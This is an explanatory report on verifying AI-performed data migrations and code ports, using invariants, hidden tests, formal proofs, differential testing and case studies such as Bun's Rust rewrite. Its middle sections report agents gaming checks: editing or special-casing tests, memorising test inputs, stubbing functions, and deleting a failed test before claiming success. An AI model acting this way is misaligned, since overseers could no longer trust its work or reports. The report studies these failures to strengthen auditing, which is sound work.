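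According to one theorem, any method that estimates calibration error without labels (verdicts from an oracle) has a worst-case error of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds however many outputs the method examines and however capable the judge is. The proof uses two situations with identical inputs, outputs and confidence levels but different right answers. A method without labels returns the same result in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

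This argument applies to a reviewer that reads the branch office's records one at a time. The old and new entries look the same whichever date the clerk meant, so even a more capable model couldn't tell which was intended. The argument doesn't apply to the altered credit limit. The instructions are to copy the amount, and the old record has 1,500, so that record in effect serves as a label showing that 15,000 is wrong.

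In tests on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, models' confidence correlated with their accuracy, so it can help find errors. Wang's description of self-evaluation as providing "zero information" refers to calibration error.

Wang also shows that when a sample is expected to contain fewer than about one error, no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself. The same threshold applies to counting errors, although the chance of finding one rises gradually with sample size. If one customer record in 50,000 is wrong, a random sample of 3,000 has a 5.8% chance of containing at least one error, a sample of 50,000 has a 63% chance, and a sample of about 150,000 has a 95% chance.

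Better models are also harder to audit by counting errors, but the effect is smaller than for measuring calibration error. When errors become ten times rarer, keeping the uncertainty at a fixed fraction of the error rate takes about ten times as many records for counting errors, but a hundred times as many for measuring calibration error. On MMLU, with an error rate of 16%, Wang puts the smallest verifiable difference at 2.8 percentage points for calibration and 0.6 for accuracy.

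Wang finds that the work of verifying calibration can multiply with every step of a process, so a ten-step agent might take 1,024 times as much work to verify as a single step. This result also doesn't apply to an auditor who compares the final records with their sources, because that auditor doesn't need to estimate anything about the steps in between. The number of steps affects the sample size only if it changes the final error rate.

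Wang proposes active querying, in which the auditor chooses which confidence levels to test instead of taking questions at random. This removes the need for extra questions when the calibration gap changes abruptly between confidence levels. In a test on MMLU, 2,000 chosen questions were enough to estimate the calibration error to within about 0.9 percentage points for each of three models. Counting wrong records doesn't require such extra checks, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain there. Choosing which records to check helps with counting only where errors are more concentrated, as they are among the records the AI reviewer flags.

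## Checking properties that must not change

If a model changes one of ten million customers' credit limits from 1,500 to 15,000, the total of all the limits rises by 13,500. A program that compares the totals before and after will detect this unless another error cancels it out. A random sample would have to include 9.5 million records to have a 95% chance of containing the error.

The total is an invariant, a property that must hold if the transformation is right. Unlike random sampling, checking a total doesn't get less effective as errors get rarer. It also raises no false alarms, as long as the property must hold. For example, merging duplicate customers should reduce the row count by the number of records merged away, so a check for an unchanged count would fail even if the agent did everything right.

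### From row counts to round trips

Suppose each record is one kilobyte, so each version of the data is 10 gigabytes, and the company's computer reads 200 megabytes per second. One pass through one version then takes 50 seconds. The table lists the main kinds of invariant roughly from weakest to strongest, though a weak check sometimes catches an error that a stronger one misses.

| Invariant | Work for ten million records | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
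|---|---|---|---|
| Row count | One pass through each version | Dropped or duplicated records | A dropped record offset by an invented one |
| Total of each amount | Part of the same passes | A limit of 1,500 that became 15,000 | Changes that cancel out |
| Unique keys and references between tables | Sorting or indexing, usually minutes | Two customers with one number, or a contract whose customer no longer exists | A contract attached to the wrong existing customer |
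| Allowed values | One pass through the new version | 31 February, or a negative credit limit | Any wrong value that is valid |
| Hash of the fields that should stay the same, keyed to each customer | One pass through each version and about 160 megabytes of storage | Any change to those fields | Errors in fields that should change |
| Relation between old and new record | One pass through both versions together | A number in the new note that isn't in the old record | The right number in the wrong place |
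| Round trip | A second conversion of every record | Lost information | A mistake that the return conversion undoes |

These checks cost little to run, except for a round trip that needs a language model, which takes ten million more model calls and might cost as much as the original job. For the other checks, most of the work is going through the 20 fields and specifying which should stay the same, which should change, and how.

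A total for the whole collection shows that something is wrong but not where. A separate total for each of the company's 2,000 files would narrow the search to 5,000 records.

A hash keyed to each customer shows which record changed. If credit limits and telephone numbers are separate fields that the job should copy unchanged, these hashes would reveal all 50 scattered errors with no false alarms. The AI reviewer in the earlier example caught 45 of them and also flagged about 10,000 correct records.

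Hashes don't help if those details were in a free-text note that the model rewrote, because the text is supposed to change. A program can still check that every number in the new note appears somewhere in the customer's old record. This would catch the extra zero and the stranger's telephone number. But it would raise a false alarm when the model correctly writes "1.5k" as 1,500, and would miss a note that gives the customer's balance as the credit limit.

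### Two swapped balances

Suppose customer A had a balance of 1,200 and customer B had 4,700, and the transformation swapped the two balances. The number of records and the total, average, largest and smallest balance would stay the same, and every customer number would still be unique. A sorted list of all ten million balances would also be identical to the old one, so a hash of that list, or any other statistic that depends only on it, would miss the swap.

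A hash keyed to the customer combines the customer's number with the balance before computing the fingerprint *h*. The old and new versions then differ for both customers:

$$h(A,\ 1200) \neq h(A,\ 4700), \qquad h(B,\ 4700) \neq h(B,\ 1200)$$

As the swap shows, an invariant misses every error that preserves it. Shuffling the ten million balances among the customers would not change the count, the total or the sorted list. A keyed hash would reveal practically any such shuffle, but the auditor can use it only when they know the correct values in advance. The fields that the transformation had to change therefore usually get weaker checks than the fields it was supposed to leave alone.

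### A wrong date that passes

The branch office's dates are in a field that had to change. The intended 3 April and the program's 4 March are both real dates in the same year, so a check of allowed values accepts either. A check that the old and new dates contain the same three numbers also passes. A chart of the branch's dates over the year would look normal too, because the day and month can only be swapped in dates up to the 12th of a month, and if those dates are evenly spread, they remain so after the swap.

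Rules that use other knowledge about the dates work better. Suppose they are account opening dates, and no customer can make a payment before opening an account. This rule catches an error only if the swap moves the opening date past the customer's first payment. Only half of the swaps move the date later, so the rule could catch at most about 75 of the 150 errors. If the branch opens accounts only on weekdays, about 45 of the 150 swapped dates would fall on a weekend. An auditor who saw that many weekend openings at one branch would soon find the other 105 errors.

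The round trips that DELEGATE-52 used to grade models can also serve as a check on a finished job. If *f* is the forward conversion and *g* the return conversion, the check is

$$g(f(x)) = x$$

for every record *x*. Passing it proves that *f* never turned two different inputs into the same output, so no information was lost. But it doesn't prove that *f*(*x*) is right. Here, *f* reads 03/04/2021 month-first and stores 4 March. If *g* also writes dates month-first, it turns 4 March back into 03/04/2021, and the two mistakes cancel.

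Some of the branch's other dates would fail the round trip. The program correctly reads 25/04/2021 as 25 April, but *g* writes it as 04/25/2021, which doesn't match the original. About 251 of the branch's 415 numeric dates have a day above 12, so the round trip would flag those correct records and pass all 150 wrong ones. An auditor who looked at the flagged records would quickly see that the branch writes the day first. But an agent that only has to make the check pass could have *g* reproduce each date's original style, which would remove that clue.

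Having someone else write *g* from the specification, without seeing *f*, helps catch coding slips, but not cases where both programmers misread the specification in the same way. Round trips also fail on correct records when the job is meant to discard something, such as extra spaces, so the auditor first has to remove the same things from the original.

### Comparing two databases row by row

When a company moves data without meaning to change it, a ready-made tool can compare the entire copy with the original. *MOLT Verify* (2025) describes one that Cockroach Labs offers to customers moving to its database. The tool first checks that each table exists on both sides and that the columns have the same names, types and constraints. It then reads both versions in the order of their primary keys (the unique identifiers of the rows) and compares every value, by default in batches of 20,000 rows.

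The tool reports how many rows match, differ, are missing, or exist only in the new database. It would report the swapped balances as two rows that differ. If the old database is still in use, a row can change between the two readings and look like an error, so the tool can retry mismatched rows before reporting them. Cockroach Labs still recommends a final run while nobody is changing the data.

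The tool checks whether the values in the new database are identical to those in the old one. This makes it a poor fit for a job that reformats every address, because all ten million rows would differ. An auditor can instead copy only the fields the job should not change from each version and compare the copies. Records that the job split or merged need separate treatment.

### Rules inferred from the data

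Software can also propose invariants. Daikon, a research tool from the late 1990s, observes a running program and reports properties that held every time, such as a list being sorted. Some data-testing tools do something similar by profiling a table. If every customer number in the old data has eight digits, the tool proposes this as a test for the new data.

A rule like this describes the records the tool has read, and it may not hold for every correct record. Suppose a profiler reads 3,000 records. A rule that 0.1% of correct records break still has a 5% chance of holding in all 3,000. If the profiler tests 200 such rules, about ten will pass by chance, and each will flag about 10,000 correct records in the full collection.

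Profiling all ten million old records avoids most of these false alarms, but then one odd record is enough to rule out a useful test. A single account opened on a Sunday would eliminate the weekday rule. Allowing exceptions in up to 0.1% of records would save the rule but make it useless for the collection as a whole, where 45 extra weekend dates are far below the limit. Applied to each branch separately, the same rule would work, because 45 of 5,000 records is 0.9%. (The profile must come from the old data or another independent source. A rule inferred from the new data would describe whatever the transformation did, including its mistakes.)

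A language model can propose properties to check based on what code means as well as on examples. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers properties a program should have and tests them on many generated inputs, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. The agent found bugs in widely used Python packages, including pandas, and the developers have fixed several. The researchers validated the findings extensively by hand before reporting them. A company should do the same, because a failed test may only mean that the model inferred the wrong property.

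### Proof for every possible input

The checks so far cover only existing records. A formal proof can establish that a program has a given property for every possible input, and another program can check each step of the proof.

*Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (Wang, Dillig and colleagues, 2017) presents Mediator, a tool for checking that a program is still equivalent to the original after developers reorganise its database and rewrite its code. The two programs are equivalent if, after any sequence of updates, the same query gives the same answer in both. There are infinitely many such sequences, so nobody can test them all.

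In one example, a medical notification system kept its subscribers in a single table with an identifier, a name and a filter, and the developers moved the filters into a separate table. Mediator looks for a statement that relates the old database to the new one. Here, the statement is roughly that the identifiers and names are the same in both, and that joining the two new tables gives back the old one. Mediator must then prove that every pair of corresponding updates keeps the statement true, and that corresponding queries return the same answers whenever it is true. The statement is true when both databases are empty, so it stays true after any number of corresponding updates.

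Mediator proved equivalence for 20 of 21 programs from textbooks and real web applications. It verified 10 of the 11 real applications in under 50 seconds on average.

This proof is about the programs and doesn't check the ten million records that a migration moved. If the migration swapped two balances, the new program would report the wrong ones. The company can test the connecting statement on the migrated data by joining the new tables and comparing the result with the old table. If they match, the proof covers the system from that point on, because every later update keeps the statement true.

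Proofs used to take specialists years, but language models have made them much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 existing test programs, each of which tries to make part of a library fail by feeding it inputs. They establish that, within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

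Proofs that a program never crashes do little about silent errors. A program that reads every ambiguous date as month-first could still be proven never to crash. Proofs can also cover correct results, but only when someone can state exactly what a correct result is. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published specification.

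### When the specification is wrong

The branch office has no published specification for its dates. If the company writes one in which all ambiguous dates are month-first, a computer will accept a proof that 03/04/2021 becomes 4 March. All 150 wrong records will then match the specification. A specification can also be incomplete. If it covers dates but not telephone numbers, the telephone numbers could be wrong even though the proof is valid.

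*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how a model made a false claim provable. The claim, which was deliberately wrong, was that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) When the model translated this into formal language, it declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an if-then statement whose condition is never met counts as true whatever it concludes. In the same way, a theorem that the converter is right "for every record with a declared date format" would be true but useless if no record declared one.

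The formal model can also differ from the real program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of a piece of server software. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard it is to do well, but their examples are specific enough to support their point.

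Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved and everything the proof takes on trust. The no-crash proofs rely on the models of the processor and of Linux, among other things, but not on the compiler, because they are about the compiled program. An auditor should ask for a list of the proved properties and trusted components before accepting a proof in place of a sample.

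### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

An agent that knows about a check can pass it without fixing the error. Suppose an agent knows that the credit limits must add up to the old total and finds that they are 13,500 too high. It could look for the altered limit, or it could subtract 13,500 from another customer's limit. The totals would then match, but two records would be wrong instead of one. Weak invariants are the easiest to satisfy this way because many wrong outputs preserve them. With a keyed hash, the only practical way to pass is to restore the right value, unless the agent can alter the check.

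Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On realistic tasks with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On small, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that handled the tested cases separately.

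A company can create the same conflict by accident, for example by telling an agent to merge duplicates while requiring the row count to stay the same. No honest output can satisfy both requirements. Letting the agents stop and ask a person for help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating, especially on the small problems.

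Newer measurements are mixed. In September 2026, *CheatBench* (2026) still found that leading models were highly prone to cheating. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Models probably cheat much less in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke cheating. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete.

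On large jobs, agents may also copy one another's cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If thousands of agents share a log while they port a program, it would be sensible to remove rejected work from the log as well as from the output.

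### Keeping some checks unseen

The usual way to prevent cheating is to show the agents some checks and hide others. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks, because tests help honest work too. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on the ordinary versions but stopped only the cheating that relied on editing the tests.

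*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used visible and hidden tests on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden ones combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might join tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test might do both in the same query. All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for bigger programs. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

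One agent in that study wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Most gaps between visible and hidden test scores don't prove intent, however. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug. An auditor can use the gap without establishing intent, because the visible score overstated the quality of the work either way.

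Hiding a check's text isn't enough if the agents can still run it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had agents port a data table for websites from the React programming framework to Angular. The instructions asked for a reusable library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

Agents without access to the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In the 11 runs where agents used the tests, they passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, parts of the library were missing or unused because the agent had put the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page. The researchers confirmed this by disabling the unused library code, which didn't change the test results. Auditors can also disable a component and rerun the tests. If no test fails, the tests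 provide no evidence that the component works.

Error messages can leak information too. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), running the hidden tests on a faulty program could print the exact expected text. For the customer records, the agents could see the row counts and overall totals while working, and the auditors could withhold the keyed hashes, the branch totals and the weekday rule.

A hidden check also loses some of its value each time the agents learn its result and try again. The company can therefore reserve at least one check for the finished output, as it does with a random sample.

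## Comparing the old and new systems on the same inputs

An invariant or a hidden test works only if someone has stated in advance what a correct result looks like. A company that still has its old system can instead use differential testing, which uses the old system's outputs as the expected results.

William McKeeman described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), based on tests of C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. The tests used thousands of random programs, too many for anyone to work out the correct outputs by hand. McKeeman instead compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler crashed, or its version of the program printed something different, at least one compiler probably had a bug.

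The random programs also had to reach the part of the compiler under test. McKeeman generated them at seven levels of quality, from strings of random characters to programs that every correct compiler must treat the same way. Random characters mostly test whether a compiler rejects nonsense. Similarly, if the test requests for the ten million customer records all contain invalid customer numbers, both systems will reject them, and their agreement will be no evidence about the balances.

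In a migration, the auditor chooses the inputs, runs both systems on them, normalises the outputs and examines what still differs. Normalising removes differences that don't matter, such as 1500.00 in one system and 1,500 in the other. Someone then has to work out whether each remaining difference is a new error, an intended change or an old error that no longer occurs.

### Shadow reads and second conversions

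For a database, the easiest source of inputs is the company's own traffic. In a shadow read, the old system answers a request as usual, a copy of the request goes to the new system, and a program compares the two answers. The user gets only the old system's answer, so a wrong answer from the new system doesn't affect them.

Suppose each customer record has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being requested on any given day. In 30 days, shadow reads would cover about 3% of the records, including about six of the 200 wrong ones. That is as good as checking a random sample of 300,000 records, and a program does the comparing. But real requests aren't random. An active customer's record may be requested every day, while a closed account's may never be, and a test in June includes no year-end statements.

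Uber's engineers dealt with this problem when they moved more than a trillion ledger entries from Amazon's DynamoDB to LedgerStore, Uber's own database for financial records. People planned and ran this earlier migration, which Uber described in 2024. Shadow reads covered the entries that live traffic requested, and a separate offline job compared complete copies of the data to cover the rest. The engineers wanted at least 99.99% agreement in the shadow reads, which would allow 100 million differences across a trillion entries. Some differences were false alarms, because the new database's indexes took a few seconds to update and a comparison in that interval could report an entry as missing.

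The company can also have a programmer who hasn't seen the first converter write another one from the same instructions, run it on all the old data and compare the two results record by record. This covers the closed accounts too. If the second program works out each file's date style from unambiguous entries such as 25/04/2021, its results will differ from the first program's on exactly 150 dates, all from one branch office. But if the second programmer also assumes that the month comes first, the results will match on all 150 wrong dates and the comparison will miss them.

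The free-text notes are harder to compare, because a model that writes the same note twice will rarely choose the same words. The auditor can instead compare facts, such as every amount and telephone number in both versions. If a second run also makes about 50 scattered errors, independent of the first 50, the facts will differ in about 100 records. One person could check those against the old records in 50 minutes. In practice there would be more differences, since one version may mention an amount that the other reasonably leaves out. The second run also doubles the cost of the model calls, and the comparison will miss any error that both runs make.

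### How a comparison can hide errors

The normalising step can contain the same bug as the new system. For a customer of the branch office, the old system returns the text 03/04/2021, meaning 3 April, and the new one returns 4 March 2021. The comparison program has to convert one format into the other, and if it reads the old text month-first, it will report a match for all 150 wrong dates.

It is better to compare the systems where the old one acts on the date instead of displaying it. If the old branch software sent an anniversary letter on 3 April and the new system schedules it for 4 March, an auditor can see the difference without interpreting the text. This works only if the old software did something that depended on reading the date correctly.

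Some outputs change every time a program runs, such as timestamps, random identifiers and the order of unsorted rows. Running the old system twice on the same input shows which parts vary on their own. Auditors often leave those parts out of the comparison, but this hides real errors in them, such as a timestamp in the wrong time zone. Giving both systems the same clock and starting point for their random numbers keeps more of the output comparable.

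Intended changes cause a similar problem. If the job puts all telephone numbers into a new format, nearly every record will differ. An auditor who tells the program to ignore the telephone field will miss any customers who now have someone else's number. It's safer to apply the intended change to the old number and compare the result with the new one. Similarly, sorting complete rows before comparing them is usually harmless, but sorting each column separately would hide two swapped balances.

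### Ladybird's identical syntax trees and bytecode

One of the strictest comparisons of an AI-assisted port comes from Ladybird, an open-source web browser. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes moving part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling, the project's founder, directed two coding agents with hundreds of small prompts, then had different models look for mistakes. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of code.

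The ported part parses a web page's JavaScript into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and then turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. Kling required both outputs to match those of the C++ version byte for byte, and they did in every case Kling checked. The port also caused no regressions (failures in things that used to work) in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests.

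Kling then browsed the web while both versions ran in lockstep on every script, and checked that their outputs matched. This is a shadow read applied to a program. It tested both versions on code that no test author had chosen, although Kling doesn't give the number of scripts or sites.

Comparing bytecode is much stricter than comparing finished web pages because it also covers parts of a script that never ran during the test. If the new version mistranslates a line that runs only when a payment fails, the page will look right as long as the payment succeeds, but the bytecode for that line will be different.

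To produce identical bytecode, the Rust code had to imitate details of the C++ code, such as how it assigns values to registers, and Kling accepts that the result isn't natural Rust. The team plans to simplify the code once they are comfortable retiring the C++ version. Intended changes in the bytecode will then no longer count as errors, but the team will also lose its strictest comparison. Bugs in the old parser or bytecode generator presumably survived the port, since fixing them would have changed the output.

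### Volatility3's 115 differences

Volatility3 is a widely used tool for examining a copy of a computer's memory, for instance after a break-in. In *Rusting Volatility*, Gharaibeh and Baggili report using language models to rewrite 38 of Volatility3's Linux plugins from Python to Rust, 29,028 lines in all. They ran both versions of each plugin on 11 memory samples. After dropping one unstable combination of plugin and sample, they had 417 pairs of runs.

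They normalised the outputs only by removing empty lines, then hashed each one and compared the hashes. The outputs were identical in 255 pairs, or 68.9% of those that could be compared, and different in 115. The other 47 pairs could not be compared because the Python version had failed.

A hash only shows that two outputs differ, so the researchers had to look at the outputs themselves to find out why.

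| Cause of the difference | Pairs of runs | Is the Rust output wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Same rows in a different order | 46 | No |
| Different formatting, such as capital letters in hexadecimal numbers | 35 | No |
| Rows missing from the Rust output | 23 | Yes |
| Different values | 11 | Yes, in most cases through faulty handling of integers |

About 70% of the differences were harmless, but 34 of the 370 comparable pairs, or 9%, had missing rows or conflicting values. These errors are serious in a forensic tool because an investigator has no reason to suspect that a region of memory is missing from the output. The researchers say the defects need fixing before anyone uses the port in real investigations. The port still met their target of more than 60% identical outputs, so a match rate is weak evidence of correctness until someone has examined the mismatches.

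The Python version failed on 47 runs, while the Rust version completed every run, which Gharaibeh and Baggili count as an advantage. But on 11 of those 47 runs, the Python plugin that looks for hidden kernel modules stopped with an error because it lacked information about the system, while the Rust plugin returned an empty list. An investigator could easily take that to mean that nothing was hidden. In those cases the Rust version seems to have failed too, but without reporting an error, and the comparison couldn't reveal this because the Python version had produced no result to compare against.

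The samples came from only two versions of the Linux kernel and included no memory that an attacker had tampered with. Even a perfect match on all 417 pairs would have been weak evidence about other kernel versions or tampered memory.

### Krieger's parity check

Volatility3 had a set of plugins to run one by one, but Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had to choose the inputs for a port of an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a small script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. A separate agent worked on fixing each failing scenario, and the process repeated until all seven passed.

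Seven scenarios is a small number for a program of that size, and agents can pass the tests they know about and still get other behavior wrong. So Krieger added a final check that compared every command's output with the Python original's. Claude also designed a larger set of end-to-end tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what failed each time. These runs turned up small annoyances that Anthropic says no list of scenarios would have predicted.

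Checking every command is a clear improvement on checking seven scenarios, but a command usually has options, and its output also depends on the files and settings it reads. A command with ten independent on-off options has 1,024 possible combinations. Anthropic doesn't say how many differences the final check found, so it's hard to judge how much the earlier steps missed.

### Bun's fixed test suite

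Bun's port was about 40 times the size of Ladybird's and relied mainly on a different kind of check. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, not counting comments. Between 3 and 14 May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated them to Rust, in a change that added 1,009,272 lines. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so this is a developer's account of its own product.

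Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. Willison (2026) pointed out that they could therefore act as a conformance suite for the new version. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 assertions (individual comparisons with an expected result). The new version passed the whole suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it into the main code. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Sumner also checked by hand that the tests were running.

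Running the same fixed test suite on both versions differs from differential testing because people have already chosen the inputs and written down the expected results. Each assertion also checks only one aspect of the output. Suppose a test bundles a small program, runs the bundle and checks that it prints 42. The test will pass even if the new version leaves a megabyte of unused code in the bundle. Comparing the two bundles would reveal the extra code even if nobody had thought to check for it.

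Sumner compared the old and new versions in other ways, such as reading the Zig and Rust code side by side and measuring speed and memory use, but describes no systematic comparison of their outputs like Kling's. One user, the database software company Prisma, had found a memory leak in Bun and ran the same script on both versions. The old version passed 900 mebibytes of memory (a mebibyte is about a million bytes) after around 96 repetitions, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 mebibytes in a run of 4,096 repetitions. This is strong evidence that the port fixed that leak.

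### Reviewers and stubbed functions

At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. Each reviewer worked in a separate session without the author's reasoning and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would close it a moment later. Rust would have automatically freed the memory before then, so the library would have used it after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the bug before the merge.

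The agents' goal caused another problem. When the new code had about 16,000 compiler errors, Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile. Some replaced the functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile without doing the work, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says this behaviour stopped within a few hours.

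At least one placeholder remained in the finished port. Bun keeps a list of long file names in blocks of memory, and in the Zig version a block could hold up to 2,048 entries. The port used a fixed size of 64, marked in a comment as a stand-in until a later phase. This lowered the maximum from 8.4 million file names to 270,272. Bun crashed when some real projects exceeded the new limit, which a small test project would never get near.

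### Two regressions that the tests missed

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One involved assertions inside Bun's own code, which check that something is true while the program runs. Bun's development server keeps a graph of files so that it can update a web page when a programmer edits one of them. The Zig code added a file to this graph and, in the same line, asserted that the file had landed in the expected position:

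1. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function. The program has to evaluate what is inside the brackets before calling it, so it always adds the file.
2. The agents translated it as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which does the same thing in a debug build, the version that developers use to find bugs.
3. In a release build, the version that users get, Rust removes the whole line to save time. This removes the check and also the instruction that adds the file.
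4. The graph then lacks an entry. In some projects that use the React framework, an edit to a file leads to an error instead of an updated page.

Every test of this feature would have passed in a debug build. To fail in a release build, a test would have needed a React project of the right type and an edit that depended on the missing entry. The whole suite passed, so evidently no test checked that combination in a release build. The difference was also hard for reviewers to see, because the two lines look almost the same.

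The other regression put a stray letter on the screen. Bun's messages contain short markers for colours, such as the letter r in angle brackets, which resets the colour. A function turns these markers into codes that the terminal understands:

1. In Zig, the function converts the markers while the program is compiling, when the message is still a template. The package name goes in later, so the function never processes it.
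2. In the Rust port, the function received the finished message, with the package name already in it, and looked for markers in all of the text.
3. The interactive update command prints each package name as a clickable link, and the code that ends a link finishes with a backslash. The reset marker comes immediately after it.
4. The function treated the backslash as part of the marker's syntax and removed it. The r then appeared as ordinary text, so the package oxfmt became "oxfmtr".

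The fix was to use a Rust macro, which can process the template before the program runs. A test would have caught the bug only if it printed a link followed directly by a marker and checked the exact characters. Programs often leave out colours and links when their output goes to a file instead of a terminal, which may be why no test did this.

Differential testing doesn't require knowing the right output, so it could have caught both bugs without anyone predicting them. If the release versions of old and new Bun had run the same update command in a simulated terminal, the extra letter would have shown up as a difference. But the choice of inputs matters as much as before. Someone would still have had to include that command, and a React project to catch the other bug.

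### Fuzzing after the merge

Fuzzing can generate inputs that nobody has thought of. A fuzzer makes random changes to example inputs, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the code and changes them further. Since the merge, Bun's team has run a coverage-guided fuzzer around the clock on all of Bun's parsers, including those for JavaScript, CSS and configuration files. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Claude writes the fixes and people review them.

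The strength of the evidence from one hundred billion runs depends on what counts as a failure. A fuzzer on its own mostly finds crashes, hangs and memory errors, so it would miss a parser that misreads a number in a configuration file and carries on. Giving each generated file to both the Zig and the Rust parser and comparing the results would catch such errors, except where the parsers agree on a wrong answer. Sumner doesn't report doing this. The inputs are also deliberately strange, so the 15 fixes can't be converted into an error rate for ordinary files.

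Some differences between the two versions were improvements. Before the merge, one test checked that Bun rejected a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables, because reading it in the Zig version exhausted the memory set aside for nested function calls. The Rust version used less of this memory and could read the file, so the test failed. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the first Rust release fixes. A complete comparison of the two versions would flag many of those fixes alongside the regressions.

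### Regressions found since July

The 19 regressions are only those that somebody noticed. If users notice and report half of all regressions, there are about 38 in total, but nobody knows the real share. A stray letter on the screen is easy to report, but a slightly wrong value inside a bundled program might never be traced to Bun.

The count also came before most users had the new version. Until August, the Rust version was available only as a preview, although Anthropic had used it in its coding tool Claude Code since June. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed that change. The first full release, version 1.4.0, came out on 20 August. Version 1.4.1 followed 15 days later, and its release notes label 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions from 1.4.0 (Bun, 2026).

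Several of these regressions produced no error. Bun could write a compiled program to the wrong folder, leave unused code in a bundle, or open a new secure connection for every request when it should have reused one. Others caused visible failures, such as requests that timed out too early. The number of labeled regressions is probably too low, because the notes also list, without that label, a command that rejected an option Bun 1.3 had ignored.

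These 15 can't simply be added to the 19 and all attributed to the port, because version 1.4 included many other changes. Bun (2026) lists a different memory allocator for the JavaScript engine and rewritten data streams among them, and doesn't attribute individual regressions to the port. Ordinary development causes regressions too. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe two that first appeared in 1.4.1, months after the port. One of them gave two variables in a bundled program the same name. The program then usually failed to load, but in some cases it could run and compute wrong values. To tell whether the port was unusually risky, we would need the number of regressions in a comparable release without a port.

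### Projects without strong tests

Bun and Ladybird both started with far better tests than most software has. Ladybird could use a public suite that covers the JavaScript standard, and Bun's developers had spent years building tests that didn't depend on Zig. Anthropic warns that most projects won't have a suite like Bun's. The success of these ports is therefore only weak evidence that an agent could port an old payroll system with a few dozen tests, many of which call internal functions that won't exist in the new version.

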